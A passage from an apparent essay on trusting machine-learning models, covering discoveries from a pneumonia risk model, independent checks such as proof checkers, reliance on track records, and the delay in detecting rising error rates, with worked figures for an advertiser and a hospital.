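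A risk model can also contribute a discovery in Duede's sense. The low death rate of asthmatics in the pneumonia records might suggest that early intensive care would help other patients too. Doctors could test that in a trial, and the result would be valid whether or not they trusted the model.

### When testing alone is enough

People can ignore how a model works if a separate check can confirm each answer before anyone relies on it. The check has to cover everything that matters about the answer, and rejected or missing answers have to be harmless. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, meets both conditions. Software tests only partly meet the first, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input.

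Without such a check, people have to rely on the model's record. That is reasonable when forecasting tomorrow's temperature on an ordinary day, because the record is long, recent and drawn from the same conditions as the next forecast. The record is not enough when a storm falls outside the range of the data or an opponent chooses the cases. Someone then has to build a special test, as the storm and Go researchers did, or find other grounds for trust.

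Even a good record protects people only after some delay. In the earlier example, it took 380 labelled cases to notice a rise in error from 5% to 8%. An advertiser whose labels arrive at once would have about 0.03 × 380, or 11, extra errors before noticing. The hospital that waits until the sixth year would have made 2,280 predictions by then, with about 68 extra errors. The advertiser can easily tolerate its extra errors, but whether the hospital can depends on how its doctors use the predictions, and it would have good reason to look for the fault before the labels came in.
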